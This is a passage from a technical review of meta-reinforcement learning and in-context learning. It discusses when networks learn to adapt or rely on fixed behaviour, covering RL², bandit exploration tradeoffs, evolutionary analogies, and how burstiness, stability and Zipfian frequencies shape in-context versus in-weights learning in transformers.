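Duan and colleagues also tested small random environments with ten states and five actions where, unlike in a bandit, each action could change the state. The rewards and transitions were new in every episode. With ten attempts of ten steps each, RL² averaged a total reward of 156.2, compared with 150.2 for the best standard algorithm and 100.1 for random choice. With 100 attempts, RL² averaged 1,913.7, below the best standard algorithm's 1,973.9. Duan and colleagues suggest that ten attempts are too few to estimate the whole environment, so an agent does better if it stops exploring early, and a network trained for that length can learn when to stop. The outer learning problem becomes harder as episodes get longer.

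They then trained an agent to find a target in a maze from images alone. It had two attempts at each maze, with the same layout and target. On 1,000 new mazes, successful first attempts took 52.4 steps on average and successful second attempts took 39.1. The agent sometimes forgot where the target was and searched for it again. On mazes larger than those in training, the average fell from 180.1 steps on the first attempt to 151.8 on the second. The second attempt was no longer than the first in 71.4% of the larger mazes, compared with 91.7% of the small ones. Results varied greatly with the network's initial weights, and these figures come from the best run.

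Later tests found clearer limits. According to *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of the field, RL² improves slightly at first on simulated walking and robot-arm tasks but then hardly learns anything more. On some tasks outside the training distribution, it scored about −150, but MAML, a method that trains the starting weights for quick further updates, did no better than −400. The review could not establish why. Kuo and colleagues found another weakness in a game where an agent can give up points for unreliable hints before choosing between two doors. They trained agents on hints that were right 70% of the time and tested them on hints that were right 80% of the time. The agent trained to make predictions scored −15.9, which was close to optimal, and the standard agent scored −25.6. The standard agent's procedure did not fully carry over to the more reliable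 hints.

### Fixed policies and adaptive ones

Training on varied environments can also produce a policy that never identifies the current one. A fixed policy, often called robust, responds to a given observation in the same way in every environment, and training selects responses that work well on average. An adaptive policy responds differently once its history reveals which environment it is in. Write J_τ(π) for the expected return of policy π on task τ, and let π range over policies without memory. The expected return of the best adaptive policy then lies between two limits:

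max_π E_τ[ J_τ(π) ] ≤ J_adaptive ≤ E_τ[ max_π J_τ(π) ]

The left side is the return of the best fixed policy, and the right side is the return of an agent that is told the task. In the two-armed example with 100 pulls, the three values are 50, about 89 and 90. If the left and right sides are close together, or if gathering evidence loses more reward than it gains, the same training does not produce exploration.

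Sometimes no fixed rule of a given kind works in every environment. Suppose a controller has to bring a position x to zero, and each command u changes it to x + bu, where b is 1 in some environments and −1 in others. The rule u = −kx multiplies the position by 1 − bk at every step. For the position to shrink, k must be between 0 and 2 when b is 1, and between −2 and 0 when b is −1, so no value of k works for both. A controller with memory can push once, observe which way the position moves, and then push it toward zero. *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2026) considers other sets of systems that no fixed linear controller can stabilise but a controller with a short window of history can. The paper also proves that a standard reinforcement learning method converges for such controllers.

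To tell whether a network has learned an adaptive policy or a fixed one, researchers can freeze its weights and measure how its performance changes within an episode. A high average score across environments doesn't distinguish the two. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a maze whose goal moved between episodes. The agent took about 100 steps to reach the goal the first time and about 30 on later visits, whereas a network without memory showed no improvement. Another test is to withhold the evidence about the current environment, which should make an adaptive policy perform worse, as it did for the bandit agents without their reward input, but should not affect a fixed policy that never used that evidence.

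Researchers can also examine how choices depend on history. Binz and Endres fitted a regression to the choices that trained networks made on two-armed bandits. It measured how strongly each choice depended on the difference in the arms' estimated values and on the uncertainty about those values. Networks restricted to very simple functions relied mainly on estimated value. Looser restrictions improved performance and changed the pattern of exploration. This kind of analysis can show how a policy explores as well as whether it adapts.

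Robotics is a harder test because simulated training often varies physical properties that the robot cannot observe directly. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017), Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues randomised 95 parameters, including masses and friction, while training a robot arm to push a puck. Policies with memory coped with more variation in training and transferred better to the real robot than policies without it. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), a robot-hand policy with memory averaged 18.8 successful rotations over ten trials, compared with 4.7 for a policy without it, although individual trials with memory ranged from 1 to 50.

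These comparisons are evidence of adaptation but not proof, because memory can also help a robot smooth out noisy sensor readings. The robot hand study also found that the network's hidden state could be used to predict the randomised properties of its environment, but the policy may not have acted on that information. Mikulik and colleagues found that even untrained networks can score well on a comparison of internal states. The hidden state is stronger evidence of adaptation when combined with improvement during the episode, or with a test that changes the history but keeps the current observation the same.

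Memory does not always help. *Learning Bipedal Walking for Humanoids with Current Feedback* (2023) compares three kinds of policy for a walking robot trained under randomised dynamics. A memoryless policy earned nearly the same reward during training whether or not it received recent observations as extra input. An LSTM earned the least reward and took 36 hours to train instead of 12. Although the environments varied, a fixed response to the robot's current state was good enough for all of them.

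## When a fixed response beats adaptation

The walking robot trained in varied environments, yet a policy without memory worked best. Biologists have long asked when such a fixed response should outperform learning, which takes time and exposes an animal to mistakes that innate behaviour avoids. In a 1991 paper on the evolution of animal learning, David Stephens distinguished change between generations, which makes inherited behaviour less useful, from change within a lifetime, which makes experience less useful. Learning should therefore evolve when the best action differs between generations but an animal's own experience is a good guide to it.

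Suppose an animal chooses between two foods, and food A is better in 90% of generations. Early in life, the animal gets one piece of evidence about which food is better now, and this evidence is right 80% of the time. An animal that follows the evidence picks the better food 80% of the time, while one that always eats A does so 90% of the time. Even when the evidence points to B, the odds are 9 to 4 that A is better. If each food were better in half of all generations, the same evidence would raise the animal's success from 50% to 80%. So evidence is worth following only if it is right more often than the best fixed choice.

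Direct tests of this reasoning came late. Dunlap and Stephens (2009), in *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference*, wrote that "we have few hard facts about how learning evolves". Dunlap-Lehtilä (2009), in *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory*, described an experiment on fruit flies over 30 generations that varied how reliable the flies' experience was and how constant the best action was. Whether learning evolved depended on the combination of the two. In a second experiment, over 40 generations, flies from environments with reliable smells learned better about smells than about colours, and reliable colours had the opposite effect.

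The same reasoning applies to a network if training episodes take the place of generations. An agent that must give up reward to gather evidence also needs enough time to benefit from it.

### A safe arm and a risky one

In *Learning Not to Learn*, Lange and Sprekeler (2020) designed a two-armed bandit for which they could calculate when learning is worthwhile. The safe arm always gives a reward of 0. The risky arm has a mean reward μ, drawn for each episode from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation σ_p. Individual rewards vary around μ with standard deviation σ_l. Each episode, or lifetime, lasts T pulls. A larger σ_p makes the tasks more varied, and a larger σ_l makes μ harder to estimate.

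The risky arm loses 1 per pull on average, so an agent that can't learn should never pull it. But in some episodes μ is above 0, and the risky arm is better. The table shows how often this happens and how much the agent could gain by knowing when it does.

| σ_p | Episodes in which the risky arm is better | Average gain per pull from knowing μ | Shortest episode in which exploring could pay |
|---|---|---|---|
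| 0.5 | 2% | 0.004 | 237 pulls |
| 1 | 16% | 0.083 | 14 pulls |
| 3 | 37% | 0.76 | 3 pulls |

The last column assumes that a single pull of the risky arm reveals μ exactly. Even then, that pull loses 1 on average. With σ_p at 0.5 and 100 pulls, an agent that knew μ from the start would gain only about 0.4 in total. This is less than the loss from the first exploratory pull, so no method of exploring can raise the expected reward, however precise the rewards are. The best strategy is therefore never to pull the risky arm, even though the task differs in every episode.

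In practice the agent has to estimate μ from noisy rewards. Lange and Sprekeler considered an agent that pulls the risky arm n times and then plays whichever arm looks better for the remaining T − n pulls. The best number of exploratory pulls is

n* = argmax_n { −n + (T − n) E[ μ · p(μ̂ > 0) ] }

Here μ̂ is the agent's estimate of μ after n pulls, and p(μ̂ > 0) is the probability that this estimate is positive, in which case the agent stays with the risky arm. The first term is the average cost of exploring, and the second is the average reward afterwards. The estimate combines the prior mean of −1 with the average observed reward r̄, and weights each by its precision:

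μ̂ = ( −1/σ_p² + n r̄/σ_l² ) / ( 1/σ_p² + n/σ_l² )

If the rewards are noisy, a few pulls barely move the estimate away from −1. The agent then needs more pulls to discover a good arm, and has fewer left in which to use it. With σ_p at 1 and a lifetime of 100 pulls, the formula gives these expected totals:

| Exploratory pulls | σ_l = 1 | σ_l = 1.5 | σ_l = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.49 | −0.22 | −0.81 |
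| 2 | 2.27 | 0.17 | −1.04 |
| 3 | 2.17 | 0.18 | −1.25 |
| 4 | 1.68 | −0.12 | −1.59 |

At the lowest noise level, the agent should explore twice. At the highest, any exploration loses reward on average, so the agent should always play the safe arm. But with the same high noise and a longer lifetime of 1,000 pulls, the agent should explore about 17 times, which raises its expected total reward to about 42. The tasks vary equally in all these cases, and the best strategy depends on how noisy the rewards are and how long the agent has.

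The formula somewhat underestimates the value of exploration because it fixes n in advance. An agent that can give up after a bad first reward loses less by exploring, so learning is worthwhile over a wider range of settings than the formula implies. The conclusion for σ_p = 0.5 and 100 pulls holds either way, because even perfect knowledge would gain the agent less than it loses on one exploratory pull.

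### Networks that learn not to learn

The middle column of the table shows why the change from learning to not learning is abrupt. One exploratory pull loses reward because a single noisy result rarely justifies a switch to the risky arm. Two or three pulls provide enough evidence for a small net gain. The expected total reward therefore has two peaks, one at no exploration and one at three pulls. As the noise increases, the second peak sinks, and once it falls below zero, the best number of pulls drops straight to zero.

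To test whether trained networks learn the same strategies, Lange and Sprekeler trained LSTMs on many combinations of σ_p and σ_l, using the recurrent reinforcement learning method of Wang and colleagues. They then counted how often each network pulled the risky arm on bandits where that arm always had a mean of −1. The networks fell into the two groups that the formula predicts, and the boundary between the groups moved as predicted when the lifetime changed.

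On one side of the boundary, the networks explored and then settled on the better arm, and their hidden states settled in one of two regions depending on which arm was better. On the other side, the networks always chose the safe arm, even in test episodes where the risky arm would have given more reward. Such a network can't learn that the risky arm is better, because the safe arm gives a reward of 0 whatever the risky arm's value.

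Close to the boundary, whether a network learned to adapt depended on chance as well as the task distribution. Lange and Sprekeler trained 1,000 networks that differed only in their random seeds, with a lifetime of 100 pulls and settings for which learning was slightly better in theory. Some of the networks never pulled the risky arm, and the others explored to varying degrees. The two peaks may explain this split, since a network that has stopped exploring earns less if it starts to explore only a little. An average over many such training runs may suggest moderate exploration when many of the networks don't explore at all. Further from the boundary, all 1,000 networks adopted similar strategies.

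### Too little time to learn

Lange and Sprekeler also tested the effect of lifetime in a six-by-six maze with three hidden rewards. The smallest reward was near the start and stayed in the same place in every episode. The medium reward could be in any of five places, and the largest in any of eleven along the far edges. Both kept their positions within an episode. Whenever the agent reached a reward, it returned to the start and could set out again, so once it had found the largest reward, it could collect it repeatedly.

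In Lange and Sprekeler's examples, networks trained with lifetimes of 10 steps repeatedly walked to the small reward, those with lifetimes of 20 steps searched for the medium reward, and those with lifetimes of 50 steps searched for the large one. The mazes came from the same distribution in each case, so the short-lived networks ignored variation that the long-lived ones used. The trained agents also adjusted to the time left in an episode, going to the near reward when too few steps remained to reach the distant one.

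A behaviour can therefore be worth fixing either because it works well in almost every environment or because the better alternative takes too long to learn. In the second case, knowing the current task would help the agent a great deal, but the agent can't identify the task in time.

The length of training episodes therefore matters when conditions change later. Lange and Sprekeler tested their maze agents with lifetimes longer and shorter than the one used in training, and the reward per step fell as the difference grew. An agent that has learned to walk straight to the small reward doesn't start searching when it has more time. Lange and Sprekeler note a problem for robotics, where, to limit damage to the robot, engineers may want a controller that adapts within a few steps. But training for such a short period favours controllers that explore too little to find the best behaviour or don't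 learn at all.

Simulated evolution gives similar results with a different kind of learner. *A neural network model for the evolution of learning in changing environments* (Kozielska and Weissing, 2024) simulates 1,000 animals, each with a small neural network that predicts the quality of food. Animals spend the first part of their lives learning and the rest eating, and those that gather more energy leave more offspring. Learning was less likely to evolve when the environment was nearly constant or lives were short. Where it did evolve, the size and frequency of environmental change had surprisingly little effect on how the animals learned, but shorter lives clearly led to fewer learning trials and larger adjustments after each one.

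In *Environmental variability and network structure determine the optimal plasticity mechanisms*, Giannakakis, Khajehabdollahi and Levina (2023) evolved the learning rate of networks that estimate the value of food from its ingredients. The value of each ingredient switched between two settings. The evolved learning rate was higher when the two settings differed more and lower when the feedback was noisier. When the settings were similar and the feedback was very noisy, the rate fell to about zero, and the network kept its weights halfway between the two settings throughout its life. In both simulations, animals learn by changing connection weights during their lifetimes, so the results support the general tradeoff but aren't evidence about in-context learning.

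As switches became more frequent, the evolved learning rate first rose and then fell, eventually to zero. It fell because frequent switches within a lifetime make old evidence useless before the network can act on it. Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo (2019), in *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment*, warn that models of the evolution of learning differ in what they mean by change. Differences between lifetimes favour learning, but rapid change within a lifetime may not. *Environmental stability*, the degree to which the task stays the same from one episode to the next, describes only change between lifetimes.

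### Stability and cue reliability in transformers

A transformer that predicts labels doesn't have to gather the evidence in its prompt, but it may still do better to rely on its weights. In *An Evolutionary Perspective on Modes of Learning in Transformers*, Ku, Griffiths and Chan (2025) varied environmental stability separately from *cue reliability*, which is how accurately the information within an episode indicates the episode's task.

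Their first task used the Omniglot characters. At training step t, each of 1,623 characters c has a hidden label M_t(c), which is 0 or 1. The prompt shows two characters with labels, and one of them is the character that the network then has to label. The network can copy the label from the prompt or recall it from its weights. Each label in the prompt is correct with probability ρ, the measure of cue reliability:

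y_i = M_t(c_i) with probability ρ, and 1 − M_t(c_i) otherwise

After each training step, a character keeps its hidden label with probability γ:

M_t(c) = M_{t−1}(c) with probability γ, and 1 − M_{t−1}(c) otherwise

Ku and colleagues measure stability by α = 2γ − 1, the correlation between a character's labels at successive steps. When α is 0, each label is decided by a coin toss at every step, and when α is 1, it never changes. The network is in a similar position to the animal with two foods. The prompt gives the correct label a fraction ρ of the time, and the weights give it whenever the label they store is still current.

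The second task was to predict a sine wave, f_t(x) = A_t sin(x + φ_t), at a new point after ten examples. Random noise with variance σ² made the examples less reliable. The amplitude A and phase φ, written together as θ, changed according to

θ_t = α θ_{t−1} + (1 − α) θ̃_t

where θ̃_t is a fresh random draw, with an amplitude between 0.5 and 1.5 and a phase between 0 and 2π. A higher α keeps the new wave closer to the previous one.

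To find out which source a network was using, the researchers gave it prompts from an unrelated task. They measured its error against the answer that the prompt implied, E_ICL, and against the answer for the current training task, E_IWL. The preference score is

S_ICL = E_IWL / (E_ICL + E_IWL)

As in the test by Singh and colleagues, a score of 1 means the network follows the prompt, and a score of 0 means it follows what is stored in its weights. For example, if the prompt and the weights imply different labels and the network gives 90% probability to the prompt's label, the errors are about 0.11 for that label and 2.30 for the other, and the score is 0.96. A network that gives each label 50% scores 0.5. A score near 0.5 can therefore mean either that the network mixes the two strategies or that it has learned neither.

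Ku and colleagues trained a small transformer for 50,000 steps in each run. For both tasks, they tested every combination of 11 levels of stability and 12 levels of cue reliability, and in a further experiment they tried nine sizes of character set. They ran each of these 273 settings with three random seeds, for 819 runs in all.

By the end of training, networks in very stable environments relied mostly on their weights, while those in changing environments relied on the prompt if its cues were reliable. One heading in the paper's results section reads "Stable environments favor ICL" (in-context learning), but the abstract and the data under that heading show the opposite.

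In the Omniglot task, cue reliability was the main influence on the network's strategy for all values of α below 0.95. The threshold is this high because whether an environment counts as stable depends on how quickly the weights can learn it. Even at a correlation of 0.95, each label flips about once every 40 training steps. Each step contains 128 episodes, so the network has to label any given character only about once in 13 steps. That gives it about three attempts before the label flips, which is far too few for slow weight updates. With α at 0.999, a label lasts 2,000 steps on average and the character comes up nearly 160 times.

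The sine-wave results are harder to interpret because, in the equation for θ, α affects more than stability. Each new wave is partly an average of earlier ones, so a higher α also makes the waves more alike over the whole of training. With α at 0.8, the amplitudes and phases eventually spread only a third as widely as the fresh draws. One fixed wave stored in the weights could then remove more than two thirds of the error left by always predicting zero, compared with none when α is 0. The test prompts still used the full range of waves, so a network with a low score may have failed because the waves were unfamiliar rather than because it relied on its weights. The Omniglot task provides clearer evidence that stability itself matters, because its two labels remain equally likely at every level of stability below 1.

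Stability made the networks rely on their weights only when the prompt was imperfect. When the labels in the Omniglot prompts were always correct, the networks continued to rely on the prompt even if the labels never changed, though memorizing the labels could also have given perfect answers. Ku and colleagues suggest that using the prompt may be very easy for a transformer, or that storing 1,623 labels may be too difficult. Another likely reason is that copying from the prompt leaves very little error, and only errors drive the weight updates that would store the labels.

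### Which strategy comes first

A network's final preference for the prompt or its weights doesn't show how that preference developed. In the Omniglot task with permanent labels, networks relied on the prompt early in training and gradually moved to their weights. With sine waves and α at 0.8, they relied on their weights first and came to use the prompt later, especially when its examples were accurate.

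Ku and colleagues argue that a network first adopts whichever strategy is easier to learn, using the prompt or memorising in its weights, even if the other is better in the long run. Using the prompt is easier for labelling characters, because the network only has to find the matching image and copy its label rather than memorise labels for 1,623 characters. For sine waves, memorising is easier, because the weights can quickly store one approximate curve, whereas using the prompt requires fitting a new curve to ten points each time.

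They measured the difficulty by prequential codelength, which adds up a network's errors while it learns:

L(D) = − Σ_t log P(y_t | x_t; w_{t−1})

Here w_{t−1} stands for the weights after training on all the earlier data, so each prediction is scored before the network trains on its answer. A network that learns quickly makes few errors and therefore has a short codelength. The researchers measured codelength by summing the training loss over all 50,000 steps. They measured it for in-context learning in an environment that changed completely at every step but had perfect cues, and for in-weights learning in one that never changed but had very poor cues. In-context learning had the shorter codelength for Omniglot, and in-weights learning had the shorter one for sine waves. In both cases, networks first adopted the strategy with the shorter codelength.

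Two tasks are too few to establish a rule, and they differ in many other ways. Changing the difficulty within one task is a stronger test. To make the labels easier to memorise, Ku and colleagues reduced the number of Omniglot characters from 1,623 to as few as 100, with α at 0.999 and prompt labels that were right 95% of the time. It takes about 12,900 episodes on average for the network to be asked about all 1,623 characters at least once, but only about 520 for 100 characters. With the full set, the networks relied more on the prompt than on their weights throughout training. With 100 characters, they relied much more on their weights at first, with a score below 0.2, and later switched to the prompt.

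The early reliance on weights makes sense given how long the labels last. A label stored in the weights remains more accurate than the prompt until it is about 105 steps out of date. In that time the network labels each character about 8 times in the full set but about 134 times in the small one, so the weights have a good chance of staying current only with the small set.

The later switch to using the prompt has more than one possible cause. Ku and colleagues explain it by saying that the strategy that is better in the long run takes longer to develop. But they also lowered the learning rate during training, which makes the weights adapt more slowly to new labels and could itself push a network towards using the prompt. A run with a constant learning rate would help separate these causes. The experiment therefore gives firmer support to the claim that how hard a strategy is to learn affects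 which one comes first than to any explanation of the switch. Other research on transience proposes further mechanisms for the switch.

### How far the comparison with evolution goes

Ku and colleagues compare in-context learning to plasticity, the ability of one set of genes to produce different traits in different conditions. Water fleas of the genus Daphnia grow a protective helmet and tail spine if they detect chemicals released by predators, and save the energy otherwise. The genes are the same in both cases, just as a transformer's weights are the same for every prompt.

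They compare the shift from relying on the prompt to relying on the weights with *genetic assimilation*, in which a trait that first appears in response to the environment becomes inherited. In experiments that Conrad Waddington published in 1953, heat shocks caused some fruit fly pupae to develop wings without the usual cross-veins. He bred only from those flies, and eventually their descendants developed such wings without heat shock. Similarly, the network in the Omniglot task with permanent labels at first responds to the prompt but later largely ignores it.

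The comparison predicts the effects of stability and cue reliability well, but it doesn't fit every result. Biologists expect plasticity to disappear in a stable environment because maintaining it takes resources, but the transformers kept using perfectly reliable cues even when the environment was stable. Networks trained on sine waves relied first on their weights and later on the prompt, the reverse of genetic assimilation. Ku and colleagues therefore limit the analogy to how a system adapts to the statistics of its environment, and don't claim that weight updates and genetic change work the same way. They also describe their two tasks as simplifications of the language that large models train on.

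Results from experiments on living things have also been less uniform than the theory. *Environmental predictability drives different routes to adaptation* describes fruit flies that evolved better survival at high temperatures in predictably changing environments, but evolved changes in reproduction in unpredictable ones. It also discusses two earlier experiments, one that found unpredictable conditions reduced plasticity in an alga and one that found no change in plasticity in another species of fruit fly.

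Evolutionary theory also suggests an effect that Ku and colleagues didn't test. According to the theory of the Baldwin effect, learning helps animals survive in new conditions long enough for natural selection to make the useful behaviour innate. If transformers work similarly, early in-context learning could help them store the same solution in their weights sooner.

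## Burstiness, rare items and changing meanings

Most of the networks described so far learned from context because their tasks changed between episodes. If labels are permanent, the weights can eventually store every answer. In-context learning can still arise because finding a label in the context can be easier to learn than memorising it, as in the Omniglot experiments of Ku and colleagues. In 2022, Chan and colleagues tested which properties of the training data lead transformers to learn from context when labels are permanent.

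### Clusters of the same character

Omniglot contains 1,623 characters, with 20 handwritten examples of each. Chan and colleagues gave every training character one permanent label. Each training sequence contained eight images, each followed by its label, and ended with a query image that the network had to label. The loss counted only the error on the query.

*Burstiness* is the tendency of an item to recur in clusters. An unusual surname, for example, may be absent from thousands of articles and then appear ten times in one. To imitate this, the researchers built bursty sequences, in which the query's character appeared three times among the eight examples. A second character also appeared three times, so that the network could not succeed by repeating the most common label. In the non-bursty sequences, they chose all the images at random. With 1,600 training characters, the query's character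 appears among the examples in only about one in 200 of these random sequences.

A bursty context is most valuable early in training. Before the weights hold any labels, the uncertainty about the answer is log₂ 1,600, or 10.6 bits. Even then, the network can reduce this to 1 bit by narrowing the answer to the two labels that appear three times, and to zero by finding the earlier images of the query's character.

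The researchers used the two tests described earlier, one with new characters randomly labelled 0 and 1, and one with familiar characters that were missing from the context. In the first test, the labels 0 and 1 already belonged to training characters, so the networks had to override those associations. When the researchers repeated this test with randomly labelled training characters, the networks did only slightly better, so their in-context learning didn't depend much on having seen the characters before.

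As the proportion of bursty sequences rose, a 12-layer transformer became better at learning from context and worse at recalling labels from its weights. In most later experiments, 90% of the sequences were bursty. A network that relied only on the context could label about 90% of the queries correctly, while one that had memorised every label could in principle label them all. Memorising the labels would therefore still have improved performance in training, so a failure to memorise them reflects how hard they were to learn.

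### More characters, more labels and more variation

Chan and colleagues fixed the share of bursty sequences at 90% and varied the number of training characters from 100 to 1,600. As the number of characters increased, in-context learning improved and in-weights learning declined. With 1,600 characters, each is the query only one sixteenth as often as with 100, but a bursty context is just as useful. In-context learning required both burstiness and a large number of characters.

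Rarity does not fully explain the decline in memorising. Even after the same number of encounters with each character, the network with 1,600 characters memorised much more slowly. One possible reason is that a larger set contains more characters that look alike.

The researchers expanded Omniglot to 12,800 characters by rotating and mirroring its images, and in-context learning improved further. However, some characters look the same after a rotation or reflection, so the same image could have more than one label. This ambiguity could itself have encouraged the network to use the context.

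They tested that effect directly by giving each character several possible labels. For each sequence, they chose one of a character's labels at random and used it throughout. Many words behave similarly. "Bank", for example, can mean a riverbank or a financial institution but usually keeps one meaning throughout a passage. If a character has m equally likely labels, a model relying only on its weights can be right only 1/m of the time, however long it trains, but it can still find the right label from the context of a bursty sequence. In-context learning became stronger as the number of labels per character increased.

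This experiment is an intermediate case between permanent labels and the coin-toss labels at the start of the report, because each sequence has a hidden task, the current choice of labels.

The last of these experiments varied the images and kept each character's label fixed. In the simplest version, every character had a single image. The researchers then added random noise to the pixels, and finally used all 20 handwritten examples of each character. To their surprise, in-context learning tended to increase with this variation. Variation makes it harder both to match the query to an earlier image and to memorise a label that works for every version of the character, but in these experiments it impaired memorising more. The effect has a limit, because a network that can't recognise two images as the same character can't use either strategy.

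### Common and rare characters in one dataset

In all these experiments, the characters were equally common, and no network maintained both kinds of learning at a high level. Large language models can do both, and their training data contain a few very common words and a great many rare ones. A Zipfian distribution describes this pattern. If x is an item's rank, with 1 for the most common, then

p(x) ∝ 1/x^α

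A larger exponent α makes the distribution more unequal, and with α at 0 all items are equally common.

Chan and colleagues applied this formula to the 12,800 characters and kept 90% of the sequences bursty. They tested in-weights learning separately on the ten most common characters and on the rest. When the characters were equally common, the network learned from context but memorised almost nothing. As the exponent increased, it memorised more of the common characters and lost its ability to learn from context. With an exponent of 1, it did well at both.

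At that exponent, the ten most common characters account for about 29% of all appearances, so the model has many chances to store their labels in its weights. A character in the middle of the ranking accounts for only about one appearance in 64,000, compared with one in 12,800 under a uniform distribution. For these rare characters, getting the label from the context is still faster than memorising it. At an exponent of 3, the three most common characters account for 97% of appearances, so memorising those three is enough for nearly all of the training. Recall of even the ten most common characters declined at this exponent, because most of the ten had become rare.

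Accuracy on rare characters stayed at chance at every exponent, which suggests that the network did not memorise them. However, this group contains 12,790 characters, so memorising a few dozen of the more common ones would barely have changed the average. The result does show that the coexistence of memorisation and in-context learning depended on a division between items. The network stored the labels of common characters, and the rare ones sustained its use of the context.

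The usual in-context test compares only the scores for labels 0 and 1, and the network trained with an exponent of 1 chose well between them. When it could choose any label, it was less accurate because it often gave one that did not appear in the context. It could carry out both strategies on the same input but did not reliably choose the right one. Chan and colleagues note that word frequencies in many languages also have an exponent near 1, but they caution that the best exponent for a network may depend on how it is trained.

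In-context learning was less stable with a different mixture of common and rare characters. In *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*, Chan, Chen and colleagues used 20 common characters and 1,603 rare ones, with only two examples in each context. Their transformer first learned to use the context for rare characters, but with larger training sets this ability later faded. A long tail of rare items may therefore preserve in-context learning only while the model can't also learn those items in its weights.

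### Transformers and other designs

Chan and colleagues also trained plain recurrent networks and LSTMs on 1,600 equally common characters. They tried each design at two depths, with 15 combinations of training settings per depth. No recurrent network did better than chance on new characters. The transformers were as good as the recurrent networks, or slightly better, at recalling labels from their weights, so better memorisation could not explain why the recurrent networks failed. The researchers concluded that in-context learning depends on both the data and the architecture.

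Yet LSTMs did learn from context in the experiments of Hochreiter, Wang, Xie and their colleagues. In the Hochreiter and Wang experiments, the task changed between episodes, so memorising one answer could not work. When labels are permanent, a recurrent network can reduce its loss by memorising them and may never learn to use context, so its failure under these conditions does not show that it lacks the ability.

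Lee, Jiang and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2023), in *Is attention required for ICL?*, compared 13 designs on both kinds of task, including transformers, recurrent and convolutional networks, and state-space models, which carry a fixed-size state like recurrent networks but can process a whole training sequence in parallel. One task paired symbols at random in every prompt, so memorising the pairs was useless. On the hardest version, with 31 examples, Mamba, a state-space model, averaged 80% accuracy. LSTM runs averaged 16%, although the best reached 74%, so the LSTM could learn the task, but only with unusually favourable training settings.

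Lee and colleagues then repeated the Omniglot experiment with permanent labels in 1,512 training runs. When no sequences were bursty, none of the designs learned in context. When 90% or all of the sequences were bursty, plain recurrent networks, LSTMs and a third recurrent design learned in context in their best runs, contrary to the earlier result. On average they still failed, and the researchers attribute the successes to luck in their search over training settings. A simple convolutional network was the only design that never learned in context. All 1,512 runs reached almost perfect accuracy on the training data, so the networks that failed the in-context test must have solved the training task another way, presumably by memorising.

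The results also differed between transformers. When half of the sequences were bursty, a network with the design of Llama 2 strongly favoured the context, while one with the design of GPT-2 did not. Lee and colleagues suspect that this is because the two designs represent an item's position in the sequence differently. So knowing that a network uses attention is not enough to predict which strategy it will learn from a given dataset.

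Networks can learn in context even without attention or recurrence. In *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks*, Tong and Pehlevan (2024) trained multilayer perceptrons, the simplest kind of feedforward network. The networks received the whole context at once, so they did not need a memory. In place of characters, the researchers used clusters of points, each with a permanent label. With few clusters, the networks memorised the labels, and with more clusters they switched to using the context. Transformers made the same switch with somewhat fewer clusters.

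In one version of the task, there were 2,048 clusters and 32 labels, and each context contained four points from each of two clusters. With limited computation, the perceptrons' loss levelled off near the value expected from guessing between the two labels in the context, but it fell almost to zero with more computation. This fits the two steps of learning from bursty sequences, in which a network can narrow its choice to the labels in the context before it has learned to match the query to an example.

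Tong and Pehlevan generated new data throughout training, and they expect transformers to have an advantage when data are limited. On a separate task, fitting a linear function, their perceptrons failed completely with more than 26 examples in the context. *Is In-Context Universality Enough?* (2025) proves that perceptrons with trainable activation functions can approximate any continuous function of a context and a query. According to the paper, since both designs can represent a solution, the advantage of transformers must come from how efficiently they learn from data or how well training finds a solution.

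Changes to a transformer can also shift the balance between in-context and in-weights learning. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) uses permanent Omniglot labels and only bursty sequences. Transformers that gained layers during training, or that applied the same layers repeatedly, tended to favour the context more than an ordinary transformer of the same effective depth. In the networks with repeated layers, this preference could come with weaker in-weights learning. The results are averages over only four runs, but they show why a threshold found with one network, whether for burstiness or for the number of characters, may not apply to another.

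### One exact copy

A bursty sequence contains the answer, shows the query's character three times, and gives the network three chances to match the query to a similar image. Bratulić, Mittal and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking In-Context Learning for Natural Datasets Beyond Language Modelling*, separated the number of appearances from the difficulty of the match. They trained a 12-layer transformer on 1,600 Omniglot characters with permanent labels. The query's character appeared in the context in 90% of sequences, and the researchers varied how it appeared.

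| Query's character in the context | Learning from context on new characters |
|---|---|
| Three different images | Appears, then fades |
| One different image | None |
| Three copies of the query image | Strong, and fades least |
| One copy of the query image | Similar peak to three different images, but fades less |

One exact copy was therefore enough, but one different image of the same character was not. Three different images may work because at least one is likely to resemble the query. The copies did not reduce in-weights learning.

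The journal version of the 2025 paper, *Unlocking In-Context Learning for Natural Datasets Across Modalities* (2026), claims that high burstiness is not essential for in-context learning, and the experiment supports this. The 2025 paper's broader conclusion, that burstiness is not essential, goes too far because a query with a copy in its context is still an item that recurs within a short sequence. All four conditions kept the answer in the context equally often, so the experiment did not test what happens when the answer rarely appears there.

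Skewed frequencies helped in-context learning but weren't necessary for it. The first version of *What Matters for In-Context Learning* (2025) compares training sets of 7,200 images from 992 characters. A Zipfian distribution improved in-context learning in ordinary bursty sequences, but a uniform distribution with exact copies gave better results. This is consistent with the work of Chan and colleagues, who had already produced in-context learning without skewed frequencies and used them to get both in-context and in-weights learning from one network.

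The two groups disagree more clearly about whether the two kinds of learning compete. Bratulić and colleagues found that ordinary bursty sequences could produce both kinds without skewed frequencies. They suggest that the earlier networks memorised poorly because even their non-bursty training sequences included the query's character once. But Chan and colleagues describe those sequences as random draws, which would rarely include that character. The cause of the disagreement is therefore unclear, and could be other differences between the networks or their training.

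Exact copies mattered more with photographs. On three collections of photographs and textures, Bratulić and colleagues found no in-context learning from bursty sequences alone, but strong in-context learning when they added copies. The journal version reports the same pattern for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with 50, 100 and 950 training categories. Two photographs of dogs can share very few pixels, so matching them is much harder than matching two handwritten examples of a letter. Burstiness within a category may not help a network that can't yet tell which images belong to that category.

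This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that variation within a character strengthens in-context learning, but the two experiments used copies differently. In the simplest version of the earlier experiment, a character appeared as the same image in every sequence, so the model had only one image per character to memorise in its weights. In-context learning was weaker than with varied images. Bratulić and colleagues copied the query only within its sequence and used different images of the same character in other sequences, so the query was easy to match but the character was not made easier to memorise.

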